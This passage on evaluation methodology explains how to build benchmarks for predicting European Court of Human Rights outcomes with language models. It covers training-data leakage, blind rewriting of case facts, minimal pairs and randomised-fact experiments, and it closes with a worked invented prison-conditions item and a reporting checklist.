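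A builder who reads a judgment and then asks "Did the authorities ignore the guard's second report?" makes the same mistake, since few people would ask about a second report that did not matter to the judgment. Builders of Strasbourg benchmarks can avoid this by using the questions that the Court put to the government before deciding. Paleka and colleagues add the general rule that a question should be used only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test.

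### Models that remember the case

The court-prediction programs of 2016 used only the data researchers gave them. A current language model has been trained on much of the public web, which may include the judgment it is asked to predict, as well as press reports and lecture notes about it. Changing the names makes a case harder to recognise, unless the facts are unusual enough to identify it.

Using only decisions made after the model's training data ends is a better protection, provided the tester knows when the data ends. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it could not identify a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November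 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit.

Using only cases from after the model's release date is safer than relying on its stated cutoff, as long as the developer does not later add news to the model's standing instructions. About half of the Article 10 cases that Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 were not even from after its stated cutoff.

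Few cases are available if a test uses only decisions made after the model's release date. Only 98 of the 914 Strasbourg judgments in 2025 found no violation, so collecting 100 such judgments would take about a year, and by then newer models would have replaced the one being tested. The test's builder could add applications that failed at the admissibility stage. If every input is a communicated case, the type of document would still not reveal the outcome.

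Another check is to compare scores on older and newer decisions. In the court-registry study, Ovcharov found that all nine models scored slightly lower on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. But the scores of the two models known to have stopped training before 2025 fell no more than those of the others, so memorisation is not the most likely explanation.

A model's memory of later events seems to matter less for some court cases than for other forecasts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* tested Qwen3.5-35B on 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, with the forecast dated between oral argument and ruling. When the model corrected its reasoning for knowledge from after that date, its score fell by only 0.002, from 0.815 to 0.813. The same step lowered its score by 0.102 when the task was to rank shares by their returns in the first months of the pandemic.

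This doesn't show that the model forecast court cases well. The score is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's probability that the party bringing the appeal wins, and y is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If that party won 71 percent of the cases, in line with the Supreme Court's average reversal rate, then always answering "71 percent" would score 0.79 on average. The case data also came partly from Oyez, whose editors may have written the factual background after the ruling. A test builder therefore has to check when the text was written as well as when the model's knowledge ends.

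Letting a model search the web causes further leaks, even with a date filter. In the same study, three models answered questions about events later than their training data, using searches limited to earlier pages. Between 17 and 19 percent of the reasoning behind their forecasts, weighted by influence, still used information from after the forecast date. The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got an article on the Electoral College, which became a natural result for that search only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A fixed archive that the test builder saved before the ruling avoids both problems.

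### Rewriting without knowing the result

Blind rewriting works best on a document written before the decision. A writer who knows neither the result nor the parties retells the facts in plain language, and a second person checks the new version against the source. If a language model does the rewriting, the case should still be pending, so that the model's training data cannot contain the ruling.

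Test builders should check whether readers can guess the outcome from a text's tone. Readers who see the full text may guess correctly from the facts, as they should, so the builder can blank out the legally important facts and ask readers to guess from what is left. On 200 items, half of them violations, random guessing will usually score between 43 and 57 percent. A higher score suggests that the wording or some leftover detail still helps readers guess the outcome.

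Training a simple program on the blanked texts as well can reveal small patterns across the whole set that readers are likely to overlook. Using several writers is also worthwhile. If one of them handles most of the violation cases, a program can learn to recognise that writer's style.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

To make a minimal pair, the builder changes one fact in the original text that should change the legal answer and leaves everything else alone. The builder also writes a third version that changes only the wording of the original, so the answer should stay the same. The model gets credit only if it answers all three versions correctly.

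A model that relies on clues common to all versions always fails, because it gives the same answer each time. A model that changes its answer whenever the text changes fails on the rewording. One that guesses at random between two answers passes one time in eight. The legal edits in *JPO*, such as a different quantity of drugs, tested only the first kind of change.

It helps to start the pairs from a clean text, though it isn't necessary. If a judge has called a detention "brief" and the builder changes its length from two days to two years, the text contradicts itself, and the pair tests how the model handles that contradiction as well as the legal question.

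Pairs also work best for rules with clear thresholds. Whether a restriction on speech was "necessary in a democratic society" rarely depends on one fact, and lawyers may disagree about whether any single edit should reverse the answer. A benchmark made only of pairs could therefore miss the kind of legal judgment that was hardest for GPT-5.4 in the Article 10 study.

### Randomised facts

An experimenter can also vary several facts independently and measure the effect of each. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They adapted a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and wrote new briefs for it. They varied whether precedent favoured the lower court's decision and, independently, whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic,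 which had no legal relevance. They randomly assigned each judge one of the four combinations.

The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A judge's reasons may therefore not explain the vote, which is a problem for anyone who wants to grade a model by comparing its reasons with a judge's.

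In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same experiment to GPT-4o. (Eric Posner is a law professor, not the judge quoted earlier.) The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) report that neither asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule nor telling it to take sympathy into account changed the result. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

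The experiment can measure the effect of precedent even if a language model remembers the real case, provided that memory shifts the results equally with and without supporting precedent. Suppose a model would uphold the decision 70 percent of the time when precedent supports it and 40 percent when it does not. If memory of the real ruling adds 20 points to both, the rates become 90 and 60, and the effect of precedent is still 30 points. The measured effect is too small when memory would push a rate past 0 or 100 percent. If memory adds 40 points, the first rate can only rise to 100 while the second reaches 80, and the measured effect shrinks to 20 points.

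It is less clear who gave the right answers. In Spamann and Klöhn (2024), *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 91 students at elite US law schools responded to precedent and not to sympathy, as GPT-4o later did, while the 31 judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Spamann and Klöhn call the influence of sympathy a bias. Posner and Saran suspect that it may reflect good judgment that experienced judges have and students lack.

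A benchmark that uses the judges' votes as labels would penalise a model for following precedent when the judges did not. For a test of what the law requires, the legal rule makes more sense as the standard, even though many of the judges would fail such a test. The builder has to state this choice.

The finding about judges is also not firm enough to serve as an answer key. Only about 15 judges considered each defendant, so a few votes could change the result. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered.

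### One item from start to finish

The following invented item uses the presumption from *Muršić* against cells with less than three square metres per prisoner. The state can rebut this presumption if the shortage of space was brief and minor and conditions were otherwise decent.

**Source.** In March 2026 the Court communicates a prisoner's complaint to the government. No judgment exists yet. Part of the summary reads:

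> For five days the applicant was crammed into a cell with only 2.8 square metres per prisoner. The governor ignored both of his complaints.

The builder records the date, who wrote the summary, and that the government has not replied. The original text goes into a sealed forecasting test, with the Court's eventual ruling as its label. A test of legal reasoning needs settled facts, so the builder writes a second version that makes up the missing details about the rest of the prison. Because this version no longer describes the real case, the Court's ruling cannot be its label.

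**Blind rewriting.** A writer who knows nothing about the case produces this version:

> A prisoner spent five days in a shared cell with 2.8 square metres of floor space per person. Before and after that he had four square metres. The cell had daylight, heating and a separate toilet, and he could leave it for six hours a day. He complained to the governor twice and received no answer.

**Variants.** One variant changes "five days" to "five months". The other keeps the facts but brings back "crammed", "only" and "ignored".

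**Labels.** Twelve lawyers judge each version, and no lawyer sees more than one.

| Version | Lawyers who find a violation | Lawyers who find none | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 2 | 10 | No violation |
| Five months | 11 | 1 | Violation |
| Five days, loaded wording | 3 | 9 | No violation |

The builder keeps the votes as well as the labels. If q is the share of lawyers who find a violation and a model gives a violation the probability p, its average squared error against the twelve votes is

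(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is disagreement among the lawyers, which no model can remove. In the first version q is 2 ÷ 12, so the lowest possible error is 0.14. A model that is certain there was no violation has an error of 0.17, and one that is certain there was a violation has an error of 0.83. Certainty in the majority view adds little error here, but certainty either way would add much more if the lawyers had split evenly.

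Keeping the individual votes also avoids overinterpreting an average. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. This is weak evidence that the models sentence better, because a program that always gives a middling sentence would also be close to the average, while real judges' sentences fall on both sides of it.

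To audit an item, the builder shows ten readers the first version without the figures, the time outside the cell or the description of the cell's conditions, and asks them to guess the outcome. Suppose the writer's first draft had said that the prisoner "had to endure" his stay, and eight of the ten guessed "violation". The writer changes this to "spent", and the guesses of ten new readers split evenly. Ten readers are too few to prove much about one item, so the builder repeats the check across the whole set. If the writer edits an item after lawyers have labelled it, new lawyers have to judge it again.

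The unanswered complaints may still make a reader sympathise with the prisoner, but they can stay because they appear in every version and cannot help a model tell five days from five months. Recognising the original application won't help it do so either.

### What to report

Ovcharov recommends publishing the majority baseline, a scan that uses no model, and masked scores for several models of different strength. The first two cost nothing to compute. Together with the history of the texts and a test on recent cases, they make a short list:

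- who wrote each text, when, and whether they knew the result
- how the cases entered the set, and how many settled, remained undecided or dropped out
- the majority baseline on the final test set
- the score of a simple keyword scan
- each model's score with the suspected giveaways masked
- each model's score on decisions made after its release, and the number of those decisions
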